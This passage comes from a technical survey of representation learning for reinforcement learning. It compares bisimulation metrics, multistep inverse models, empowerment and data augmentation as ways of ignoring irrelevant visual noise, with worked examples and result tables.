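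Merging states that are only approximately alike weakens the guarantee further. Ferns and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and distances to be at most 1. If every state lies within ε of its group's central state, their simplest bound on the resulting error in value is 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε and no value can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. On a five-by-five grid, a finer bound that uses average distances within each group followed the shape of the true error well, but it also loosened as γ rose.

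Computing the metric exactly was a more immediate obstacle, because it requires repeatedly solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In practice, the amount of computation grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, and a task with image observations has far too many states for this.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, avoided computing the metric altogether. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains an encoder so that distances between features approximate policy-dependent bisimulation distances. Training repeats these steps:

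1. The agent takes an action and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. It draws 128 stored steps at random and pairs each one with a step from a shuffled copy of the same batch.
3. The encoder turns the two observations of each pair into features zᵢ and zⱼ, 50 numbers each.
4. A transition model predicts the next features for each observation, given the action the agent took.
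5. The encoder changes slightly so as to reduce the loss below.

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂(z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

The first term is the current distance between the features, the sum of the absolute differences over all 50 numbers. The other two terms form the target, which, like the metric, adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between predicted next states. Suppose a pair shows cells 3 and 4, the agent stepped right in both, the rewards differ by 1, and γ is 0.9. If the features are 1.2 apart and the predicted next states are 0.6 apart, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, so the update pushes the features apart. When a pair shows the same cell with two wallpapers, the rewards are equal and the target is only 0.9 times the distance between the predicted next states, so repeated updates draw the features of the two images together.

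The transition model, P̂, outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature. This is a matter of convenience. Between general distributions the Wasserstein distance requires solving a transport problem, but between two Gaussians one version of it, W₂, has a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖²

The drawback of a Gaussian is that it has a single peak. If an action can take the agent either far left or far right, the model has to spread its prediction over the middle, where the agent never ends up.

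The bars over zᵢ and zⱼ in the loss mark a stop-gradient, which means that training treats those values as constants. The update can then move the present features towards the target while holding the target fixed. Agents learn value estimates in much the same way, by correcting a present estimate with a later one that they hold fixed.

Besides the bisimulation loss, Luo and colleagues list three losses that train DBC's encoder: the error in estimating value, the error in predicting reward, and a self-prediction loss, which is the transition model's error in predicting the next features. A good result for DBC may therefore not be due to the bisimulation loss.

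A theorem ties bisimulation to the ancestors of the reward, so in theory this method and the invariance programme target the same features. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues add that an encoder trained on one task should suit any other task whose reward depends only on a subset of those ancestors. Features learned for walking should work for running but not for picking up objects, because learning to walk doesn't require the encoder to represent the objects.

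### What the original experiments found

DBC's first experiments, now six years old, used nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with three kinds of background: plain, coloured circles that drift and bounce, and natural video. SLAC, which learns features by reconstructing the image, was generally the strongest method on plain backgrounds. With circles, DBC held steady while the other methods began to decline, and with natural video it did substantially better than the others, over ten runs per method. This fits the argument that reconstruction wastes capacity on the background.

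In one further test, an agent trained with only circles as distractions coped with video it had never seen. In another, new agents learned to stand and to run using a frozen encoder that had been trained on walking. The first test is more relevant to generalization because the kind of distraction changes between training and test.

The second set of experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. A car with five roof cameras had 1,000 steps to get as far as it could along a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other vehicles. The comparison included soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm underneath DBC, and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and next features but has no bisimulation loss. After 100,000 training steps the averages over 100 episodes were:

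| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes reaching 100 m | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (m) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove 45% further than SAC. Its collisions were more severe than DeepMDP's in total but less severe per metre driven. Each method had only three training runs, and three quarters of DBC's episodes ended before 100 metres, so these results are evidence of faster early learning but not of competent driving.

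### Sampled distances and unit-length features

DBC's successors mostly changed how the loss measures its two distances. In *SimSR*, Zang, Li and Wang (2021) point out that DBC sums absolute differences between present features but uses a Euclidean distance between predicted ones. In the corridor, for example, one set of features that reproduces the distances exactly gives each cell its own feature, equal to the cell's value, and sets all the others to 0. Cells 3 and 4 are then 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 apart when the differences are summed, but only 1.35 apart in Euclidean distance. DBC's target for cells 2 and 3 would be 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.21 instead of 1.71, so the loss would pull these features away from the correct distances.

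Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, removed the transport problem. Where the Wasserstein distance looks for the cheapest way to match two distributions, MICo draws one next state from each, independently, and averages the distance between them:

U(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ · average of U(x′, y′)

This makes U the expected discounted sum of reward differences between two agents that follow the same policy from different starting states. U behaves like an ordinary value estimate, so an agent can learn it from pairs of stored steps without a transition model or Gaussian assumptions. When nothing is random, as in the corridor, U equals the policy-dependent metric.

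With randomness, a state can be some distance from itself. In the earlier transport example, one state leads to cells 3 and 4 with equal probability. Two independent draws from that state disagree half the time, so on average they are 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 apart, although the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and itself is 0. Castro and colleagues handle this by storing the self-distance in the length of the feature vector and the rest of the distance in the angle between vectors:

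U(x, y) ≈ (‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²)/2 + 0.1 × angle between φ(x) and φ(y)

The angle therefore encodes the reduced distance, which is U minus half of each state's self-distance. It is zero for two images that differ only in wallpaper, provided the policy ignores wallpaper. U is an upper bound on the difference in value between two states, but the reduced distance may not be. In a two-state example from the paper, the values differ by 1.8 and the reduced distance is 1.29. On randomly generated decision processes, the reduced distance exceeded the value difference on average, by a smaller margin than either U or the policy-dependent metric did.

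The researchers added the MICo loss to five existing agents and trained them on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. All five improved. On 12 Control Suite tasks with plain backgrounds, SAC with the MICo loss did best. Replacing DBC's own loss with MICo's raised DBC to the level of SAC without the MICo loss, so DBC's loss had been hurting its performance on these tasks. The experiments measured learning on the training task, not generalization to new backgrounds.

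SimSR keeps MICo's sampling but scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between vectors. Every state is therefore at distance 0 from itself, which the SimSR paper presents as protection against collapse, where different states end up with the same features. SimSR also learns several Gaussian transition models and picks one at random for each prediction. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, a 2021 paper on the related problem of unstable feature norms, limits the length of DBC's features rather than fixing it at 1.

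In the original experiments, SimSR beat the other methods by a wide margin on three of five plain tasks and was competitive on the other two. It also did best on three tasks with video backgrounds, over five runs. Without the scaling to length 1, it failed to learn acceptably. Zang and colleagues state that SimSR's update converges to the same distances as MICo's, but MICo's distance from a state to itself is positive wherever chance plays a part, while the cosine distance from a state to itself is always zero.

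Neither method can represent the corridor's distances exactly. All of MICo's self-distances there are 0, so only the angle term remains, and it can be at most 0.31. In SimSR, the three distances among any three unit vectors add up to at most 4.5, but those among cells 2, 3 and 4 should add up to 5.42. Both methods use a metric to shape their features, which is different from learning the metric itself.

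RAP, which Jianda Chen and Sinno Pan introduced in 2022, combines both lines of work. According to Luo and colleagues' comparison, it uses DBC's Gaussian formula, measures distances between features by angle as MICo does, and has its own formula for the difference in reward. Like DBC, it also trains the encoder to predict rewards and next features.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made a more fundamental change. They argue that reward is the wrong thing to compare if the aim is to carry a policy over to new environments. Two states can earn different rewards and still call for the same actions, or earn the same rewards and call for different ones. Their policy similarity metric keeps the recursive form but replaces the difference in reward with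 the difference between the optimal policies:

d*(x, y) = difference between π*(x) and π*(y) + γ · W(next states from x, next states from y)

In the training corridor the best action is always "right", so cells 3 and 4 are at distance 0 instead of 1.9.

Suppose an agent in a new environment copies the optimal action from the state in a familiar environment that is most similar under this metric. The discounted sum of its deviations from the optimal policy is then at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two states, a factor of 19 for γ = 0.9. If the distance is 0, the copied policy is optimal. Policy-dependent bisimulation gives no such bound. Finding the most similar state, however, requires the optimal policy of the new environment, so in practice an encoder has to learn the similarities in training and generalize them.

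To train the representation, Agarwal and colleagues take optimal trajectories from two training environments and match each state in one with the most similar state in the other. The loss pulls the features of matched states together and pushes those of other pairs apart, with a weaker push for more similar pairs. They call the resulting features policy similarity embeddings.

The main test is a game in which a block moves right and must jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle to clear it. The obstacle has 26 possible positions and the floor 11 possible heights, which makes 286 versions. The agent learned by imitating optimal play on 18 versions and was tested on the other 268. The training versions were spread widely across the positions and heights, clustered in a narrow range, or chosen at random. The figures are percentages of test versions solved, averaged over 100 runs.

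| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Augmentation + bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Augmentation + policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The augmentation passes each image through a random filter that changes its colours and textures. Adding a bisimulation loss made the augmented agent worse in all three settings, because bisimulation matches states equally far from the start, where the rewards so far look alike. The distance to the obstacle matters instead, and the policy similarity metric matches states by that distance.

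Only the new metric and the new contrastive loss together beat plain augmentation. With the new metric and the kind of embedding DBC uses, the agent solved only 17.5% of the wide test versions, fewer than with bisimulation and the same embedding. With bisimulation and the new loss, it solved only 23.1%.

The method's main drawback is that it needs good, though not perfect, policies for the training environments before it can compare states. In the jumping task, it still worked well when the policies used for the metric took the wrong action 40% of the time. On the Distracting Control Suite, where optimal policies weren't available, Agarwal and colleagues used agents they had already trained with DrQ, a method based on randomly shifted images. They trained on two background videos and tested on 30 new ones. Even compared with a DrQ agent that started from the same pretrained policies, the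 embeddings raised the score from 709 to 829 on the walking task and from 219 to 282 on the cheetah task.

They also revisited the linear control problem with distracting measurements that Sonar and colleagues had used for their game between policies. With two training environments, merging states whose policy distance was near zero gave almost optimal costs in new environments, and the game did far worse. This is a strong result against the invariance programme on one of its own test problems, although the metric starts with information about optimal actions that the policies in the game have to learn.

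### The revised metric of 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to reward and tried to repair the policy-dependent metric. They object that it compares average rewards. Suppose the policy chooses at random between actions a₀ and a₁ in state s₁, and between a₀ and a₂ in state s₂. Action a₀ gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is, while a₁ and a₂ each give 1 and lead to a third state that gives 0.5 at every step. The average reward is 0.5 in both s₁ and s₂, so the metric puts them at distance 0. An encoder that merged them would leave the agent unable to choose a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

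Their repair compares the rewards of individual actions, then averages the differences. This gives s₁ and s₂ a positive distance, 4/((2 − γ)(4 − γ)), or about 1.17 for γ = 0.9. (The paper prints half that, because its calculation uses a reward of 0.5 where the example specifies 1.) But the distance from s₁ to itself is the same, because two independent draws of the policy's action in s₁ also earn different rewards half the time. The repaired distance between states therefore still doesn't distinguish s₁ from s₂. If the new method helps in such cases, the more likely reason is that it also trains a second network on state-action pairs, and that network can represent a₁ in s₁ separately from a₁ in s₂.

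The other repair changes how the method balances present reward against later states. Earlier methods fix this balance in advance, while the revised method learns a weight c, starting at 0.5, and multiplies the difference in reward by (1 − c) and the distance between next states by c. Convergence still holds if c settles, as it did in the experiments. However, Ferns and colleagues' proof of the value bound requires the weight on next states to be at least γ, which was 0.99 here, and on some tasks c fell below 0.5.

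Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the original and revised losses to DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, and trained on nine difficult Control Suite tasks with three runs each. The original MICo and SimSR losses each made the agent worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine. With the revisions, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR on all nine. The largest changes came on the hard version of a task in which an arm must reach a target:

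| Score on the hard reaching task | Original loss | Revised loss |
|---|---|---|
| MICo | 307 | 963 |
| SimSR | 95 | 857 |

Plain DrQ-v2 scored 572 there, a figure the researchers copied from an earlier paper. Removing either repair usually lowered scores. The gains are large enough to take seriously even with three runs, and they show that the revised losses speed up learning. But every background was plain, so the experiments did not test whether the features ignore distractions any better.

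## Position three: keep what the agent can control

Bisimulation depends on reward, so it is of little use to an agent that hasn't found any yet. But an agent always knows which actions it took, and the third programme uses those actions to train the encoder.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, by Alex Lamb and colleagues, gives the example of a divided freeway, where the cars on the far side of the barrier are irrelevant to the driver. A network that predicts images has to encode those cars, but one that infers the agent's action between two images does not. The amount of irrelevant detail can be very large. The 2019 remake of the video game *Link's Awakening* plays much like the 1993 original, but it takes up 5.8 gigabytes instead of 8 megabytes because of its new graphics. A model of control needs only the game's rules, so it can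 leave out the graphics that an image-predicting model has to learn.

Features learned this way don't depend on any reward, so they should suit every later task whose reward depends only on what the agent can affect.

### Why one step is not enough

A one-step inverse model predicts the action from two consecutive observations. It can ignore noise but can also merge places the agent needs to tell apart. The following example is adapted from Lamb and colleagues.

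Six rooms form a ring, numbered clockwise. The agent can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. Suppose the encoder gives rooms 1 and 4 the same features, A, rooms 2 and 5 the features B, and rooms 3 and 6 the features C. Moving clockwise leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. Moving anticlockwise does the reverse, and staying changes nothing. Two consecutive sets of features therefore determine the action, so the one-step model makes no errors even though the encoder gives opposite rooms the same features.

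The mistake shows up when the model has to predict the first of two actions. If the agent starts in room 2 and is in room 4 two steps later, its first move must have been clockwise. If it ends in room 1, it moved anticlockwise once and stayed once, in either order. With the merged features, both cases look like "from B to A". The three possible sequences are equally likely under random actions, so the model can only give each first action a probability of one third. An encoder that separates rooms 1 and 4 predicts better, so training on two-step predictions pushes their features apart.

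For a range of gaps k, a multistep inverse model takes k and the features of the observations at steps t and t + k, and predicts only the first action, aₜ.

### Why the noise drops out

Efroni and colleagues explain why this kind of prediction doesn't need the noise. Write x for the present observation, with controllable state s and noise ξ, and x′ for the observation k steps later, with s′ and ξ′. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first action was a is

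P(a | x, x′, k) = π(a | x) · P(x′ | x, a, k) / Σ_b π(b | x) · P(x′ | x, b, k)

where b runs over all actions. If the policy that collects the data ignores the noise, the exogenous block MDP lets the second factor split into three:

P(x′ | x, a, k) = q(x′ | s′, ξ′) · P(s′ | s, a, k) · P(ξ′ | ξ, k)

The first and last of these are the same for every action, so they cancel, which leaves

P(a | x, x′, k) = π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, k) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b, k)

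Only s and s′ remain. The ducks on the pond can move in any pattern, because the direction the agent walked doesn't change how likely that pattern is.

The condition on the policy is essential. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in cell 3 and is back there two steps later, having gone either right and then left, or left and then right. If it acts at random, each order has a probability of one half, whatever the wallpaper. But if it steps right whenever the wallpaper is striped and left otherwise, the first action can be inferred from the wallpaper, and training will push the encoder to keep information about the wallpaper.

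The cancellation also doesn't show that the encoder will discard the noise, only that it can. An encoder that keeps the entire image predicts the action just as well, so something else has to force it to compress.

### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), which works with fixed sequences of actions, called paths. It builds them up one time step at a time:

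1. It extends every path it has kept so far by each possible action.
2. It runs randomly chosen extended paths many times and records the last observation of each run.
3. It trains a classifier to tell from that observation which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on average across the observations, PPE concludes that they lead to the same state and drops one.

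The corridor has four paths of two steps. "Left, right" and "right, left" both end in cell 3, so the classifier can't distinguish them and PPE drops one. "Left, left" ends in cell 1 and "right, right" at the coin, so PPE keeps both. Because the agent fixes each path in advance, its actions can't depend on the noise, which satisfies the condition on the policy.

With high probability, the paths that remain reach every controllable state about as reliably as any policy could. For S controllable states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes PPE needs grows with S²A²H times a logarithm, and this bound does not depend on the number of noise states. The guarantee requires the controllable part of the environment to be almost deterministic. Its transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic system by at most 1/(4SH) in total, which is 0.000125 for 100 states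 and 20 steps. A floor on which the agent slips one time in a hundred far exceeds this limit.

The main experiment used a "combination lock", in which the agent has ten actions and a wrong action leads to a dead end. The observations contained noise that changed slowly over time. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the two shortest within 500,000 episodes. Deep Bisimulation for Control and a method built on one-step inverse models solved none. This supports the objection that bisimulation gives no guidance before the agent finds reward, though the researchers chose a task where reward is exceptionally hard to find.

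### AC-State

PPE restarts every episode from nearly the same state and acts without looking, which is impractical for most robots. Lamb and colleagues removed both requirements. Their method, AC-State, learns from a single continuous stream of observations and actions by minimizing the average of

−log P(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k), with k drawn at random from 1 to K

To force compression, AC-State in theory uses the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimize this loss. In practice, it approximates this with two bottlenecks. The first penalizes the information that the features carry about the image. The second, vector quantization, replaces the features with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes, so the encoder can output only a limited number of states.

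With unlimited data, the theorem says, this recovers exactly the controllable state. It assumes that:

- there are finitely many controllable states, and they change deterministically
- the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, and K is at least D
- the policy that collects the data tries every action in every state and ignores the noise

As the researchers acknowledge, the first assumption excludes continuous control, and the second excludes environments where a robot can break or get permanently stuck.

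One test of AC-State used a real robot arm that moved among nine positions. The camera's view also included a television playing a video, flashing lights and toy birds that dipped up and down. After six hours of random movement, which produced 14,000 images, the test measured how well another network could predict the arm's position from the learned features.

| Training objective | Position accuracy |
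|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 20.8% |
| Predict the next image | 21.3% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% |
| AC-State | 99.8% |

The one-step model also ignored the television, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, the same kind of error as in the ring of rooms.

In a second experiment, the agent explored one of nine mazes while other agents wandered through the remaining eight. Some actions sent it back to the start, so random actions rarely took it far. AC-State picked rarely visited codes as goals and planned routes to them. It made only the first action of each trip random, and trained the encoder to predict that action. It visited all 68 states within 25,000 steps, while three other feature-learning methods reached between 20 and 25. With a limit of 80 codes it reached every state, but with 50 it reached only 81% of them.

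These results are strong evidence that the method finds the controllable state when that state is small and discrete. They don't show that the features help an agent earn reward, which Lamb and colleagues left to future work.

In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023) took up that question for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try anything out. Their method, ACRO, first trains an encoder on the recorded actions with the multistep inverse loss, without using rewards. An offline algorithm then learns a policy from the encoder's features. An earlier version, *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022), introduced new benchmarks and found that other representation-learning methods can fail when the noise is complex and changes over time. Islam and colleagues report that ACRO's features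 greatly outperform those methods. ACRO allows continuous features, which the AC-State theorem doesn't cover, but it still relies on recorded actions that don't depend on the noise.

### Counterexamples and a repair

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* shows that the theorem has gaps. To separate two states, AC-State needs a third state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps, with that number at most K. The original proof assumed that D steps are always enough.

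A system with four states shows why they may not be. From state a, one action leads to b and the other to d. In every other state, both actions have the same effect: b leads to c, and c and d both lead to a. No state is more than three steps from another, so D is 3. But from any starting state, c and d are never both reachable in exactly one, two or three steps, so the loss allows the encoder to merge them. Both are reachable from a in exactly four steps, and the first action determines which of them the agent can reach.

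A larger K fixes this example. The paper proves that if some number of steps is enough, then 2D² + D steps are enough, and that some systems need a number of steps proportional to D². For D = 10, the bound is 210 steps.

When the dynamics are periodic, there may be no value of K that is enough. Suppose one action in state a starts the loop b, c, a and the other starts the loop d, e, a. One step after a, the agent is in b or d, and two steps after, it is in c or e. The model is given k, so it never needs to distinguish b from c, or d from e. But if the encoder merges b with c, the representation doesn't show whether the agent's next step will lead back to a.

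The repaired method, ACDF, adds a second loss for predicting the next code from the present code and the action. In the last example, the merged code for b and c is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the code for a, so this loss pushes the encoder to give b and c different codes. The added model predicts the next code, not the next image, so it still doesn't need to model every duck. An encoder that gave every image the same code would minimize this second loss, but the inverse loss rules this out. With unlimited data, ACDF provably finds a correct encoder.

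Merging states in a periodic system isn't always a mistake. The ring in Lamb and colleagues' original example has no action for staying put, so every move switches the agent between odd and even rooms. The agent can't influence that alternation, and the three merged states A, B and C describe everything it can control. The example therefore shows a failure of the one-step model only if the agent can also stay put.

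In a maze with periodic dynamics, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Both succeeded in every run in the original maze. The paper calls the failures "edge cases" because D steps are sufficient if the agent can stay put in at least one state. Many environments have such a state, including the corridor, where stepping into an end wall leaves the agent in place. In small simulations, the repair reduced the amount of data needed even where it wasn't strictly necessary.

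### When one image is not enough

All these methods assume that a single observation reveals the state. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) extends them to cases where the agent needs several recent observations to determine the state.

Letting the encoder read the whole history, the obvious solution, creates a shortcut. If the history up to step t + k includes past actions, it contains aₜ, so the network can copy aₜ without learning anything about the state. Removing the actions doesn't solve the problem, because the network can infer aₜ from the observations at t and t + 1 and store it. The multistep model then becomes a one-step model, with the same tendency to merge distinct states.

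Wu and colleagues instead use two encoders. One takes a short window of observations and actions leading up to step t, and the other takes a short window beginning at step t + k. Neither receives anything from between the two windows. The second encoder is needed only in training, since future observations aren't available when the agent acts. If the controllable state is deterministic and each window contains enough information to identify it, the theory behind AC-State still applies. It presumably has the same gaps here, since the proof relies on the same claim about D steps.

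### Learning from video without actions

Most video comes without a record of anyone's actions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that learning the controllable state from such video is impossible in general. If several figures move on screen, the video may not show which of them is the agent.

Levine and colleagues compare videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Suppose one agent turns left at a junction 80% of the time and the other 30%, while the clouds overhead drift in the same way for both. A classifier that guesses which agent appears in a frame can use the turn but not the clouds. With enough data, the best classifier for this simple case separates frames exactly by which way the agent turned. The full algorithm, CRAFT, applies the idea to pairs of consecutive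 frames. They prove that the amount of data CRAFT needs doesn't depend on the size of the noise, assuming that control is deterministic and that the two agents differ sufficiently in every state. CRAFT has so far been tested only on a toy problem.

A more common approach in robotics is to infer the missing actions. A latent action model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this brings back the original problem with predicting images. The reconstruction can get information about the new background only from the code, so training fills the code with information about the background. In one experiment, the second frame came from a copy of the video in which a different robot made the same movement, and the model's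 output resembled the frame with the wrong robot. Labelling a small share of the data with real actions helps, as does an image encoder that responds less to the background.

### When the data depend on the noise

Both of these papers, like AC-State and ACRO, assume that whoever collected the data ignored the noise. This is true by construction when actions are random, but doubtful when the data are recordings of people. For example, drivers slow down to look at an accident on the other side of a freeway, so in such data, what happens on that side helps predict the driver's actions.

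Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) measured what happens to AC-State when the assumption fails, in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, which also tests bisimulation under correlated noise and with a narrower reward. They used a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, and added one extra number to the observation, which was random noise. Each action was a weighted sum of a move towards a fixed goal and a push whose size depended on the noise. They then compared how much the learned features varied with the noise and with the point's position.

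When the collecting policy was 95% independent of the noise, the features encoded little of the noise. They encoded more of it at 60% independence and more still at 20%, as the derivation predicts. This is a harsh test, because once the position is known, only the noise changes the action. Data from a policy that also acted partly at random would probably show a weaker effect. Still, the result means that a multistep inverse model can't be relied on to filter noise out of arbitrary recordings.

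An agent that collects its own data can avoid the problem by acting at random, but random actions explore badly. If a third of all actions send the agent back to the start, its chance of getting through 20 steps without a reset is about 0.03%. AC-State's planner explores well and chooses actions from the learned codes, so its actions don't depend on any noise the codes leave out. But the planner needs a small set of discrete states to plan over.

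### Empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues propose to let the agent's own objective produce suitable data. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent has a set of policies, called skills. It picks a skill z in a starting state s₀ and follows it to some later state S⁺. Empowerment is the largest value, over all ways of choosing among the skills, of

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

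Empowerment is the mutual information between skill and outcome, or how much observing the later state reduces uncertainty about which skill the agent used. If four equally likely skills each reliably lead to a different room, the mutual information is 2 bits. If two of them lead to the same room, it falls to 1.5 bits. Maximizing empowerment therefore favours skills with distinguishable effects.

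In practice, a network called the discriminator predicts the skill from the starting state and the later state. The researchers treat its two inputs as separate representations. The forward representation of a state captures what the agent can do from there, and the backward representation captures how the agent could have got there. If the agent can reach a locked door and an open door in the same ways, the states beside them can have the same backward representation, but their forward representations differ.

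The agent's choice of skill has no effect on the ducks, so their positions don't help the discriminator, and reacting to them doesn't widen the range of outcomes the agent can bring about. However, the theorem shows only that at least one of the best sets of skills ignores the noise. To exclude the best sets that don't, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that each policy uses as little information about the state as its outcomes allow, and that the representations keep nothing the discriminator doesn't need. They also assume a perfect discriminator and a fully visible state.

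Keeping everything the agent can control requires further conditions. The proof covers deterministic dynamics in which, for any two states, some starting state leads to both in exactly n steps. Periodic systems can violate this condition, as they do for AC-State, so empowerment removes the assumption about the data but not the one about the dynamics. The paper shows that without such conditions, even both representations together can miss something the agent controls.

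In experiments with a point maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through images, the features varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant inputs than with the noise. This held without any explicit compression and, in the maze, for much larger networks too. Agents trained on the frozen features earned more reward than agents given the raw, noisy input. The researchers didn't run AC-State or ACRO on these reward tasks, so the results don't establish an advantage over those methods. The noise was also mild compared with a video background. In the kitchen, it was 300 random values added to an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

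## Position four: ordinary training with data augmentation is enough

An engineer who already knows that the wallpaper is irrelevant to a task can change it in the training images, keep the recorded actions and rewards, and train as usual, without an algorithm to discover this. Augmentation varies the appearance of a single environment, whereas the invariance programme needs data from several labelled ones. Augmentation also needs no transition model or metric, so errors in those can't spoil the features.

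Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state exactly what makes an alteration harmless. Let Q(x, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a at observation x and follows its policy afterwards. An alteration f, with a random setting ν such as the size of a shift, is harmless if

Q(f(x, ν), a) = Q(x, a) for every x, a and ν

An altered image still shows the same hidden state, so it has the same rewards and the same future as the original. This makes the two images bisimilar, which equal values alone would not do. Augmentation therefore gives the agent pairs of bisimilar observations, while a bisimulation method has to find such pairs from rewards and transitions.

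### Random shifts

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DrQ, uses only small shifts. It pads an 84 by 84 image with four pixels on each side, repeating the pixels at the edge, and cuts out a random 84 by 84 window, which moves the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. DrQ shifts stored images during training but doesn't shift images while the agent is acting.

For a stored step from x to x′ with action a and reward r, DrQ averages over K shifted copies of the next image to get a target, then fits M shifted copies of the present image to it:

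y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q̄(f(x′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ)

loss = (1/M) Σₘ ( Q(f(x, νₘ), a) − y )²

Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q, and a′ₖ is the action the policy chooses for the k-th copy of the next image. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right from cell 3 to cell 4, where the true value is 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct target is 0.9. If Q̄ gives 0.9 and 1.1 for two shifted images of cell 4, their average is 1 and the target is correct. Using only one of those images would have given a target of 0.81 or 0.99. The loss then pulls the estimates for both shifted images of cell 3 towards the same target, so the network can't fit the data by memorizing exact pixel positions.

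Memorization was a problem without augmentation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on three Control Suite tasks with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger encoders did worse. When they added random shifts, all the encoders performed about equally well.

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, independently proposed a simpler method, RAD, which alters each stored image once and changes nothing else. It is essentially DrQ with K = M = 1. RAD alters all the frames in a stack the same way, because shifting them separately would create false motion. Random cropping worked by far the best of the six alterations compared on the walking task. Cropping hides the border of the image and also moves the rest around, and when Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately, almost all of the benefit came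 from the movement.

The main alternative was the contrastive method from *CURL* (2020), which trains the encoder to produce similar features for two crops of the same image and different features for crops of different images. The scores below are averages over ten runs after 100,000 steps. The DrQ column comes from Kostrikov and colleagues, and the others come from Laskin and colleagues.

| Task | SAC, no augmentation | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC given the true state |
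|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 200 | 582 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker, walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Cup, catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 913 | 746 |

CURL crops its images too, so its lower scores suggest that the contrastive loss added no benefit beyond the cropping. These results are six years old, and the backgrounds were plain in both training and testing. They are evidence that augmentation speeds up learning, but they don't show that an agent can cope with a new background.

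### Stronger alterations and how to survive them

A shifted image keeps the same background, so preparing an agent for new scenery requires stronger alterations. One is *random convolution*, the random filter that Agarwal and colleagues used in their jumping game. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced another, *random overlay*, which blends the image half and half with an unrelated photograph from a collection of 1.8 million.

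Training directly on such images can ruin an agent. On the walking task with unfamiliar video backgrounds, SAC trained on randomly filtered images scored 169, while RAD, which only crops, scored 606. Hansen and Wang's remedy, SODA, keeps the strong alterations away from the policy and the value estimates. Those learn from images that are merely cropped, while the encoder has an additional loss:

‖ unit(h(φ(x̃))) − unit(φ̄(x)) ‖²

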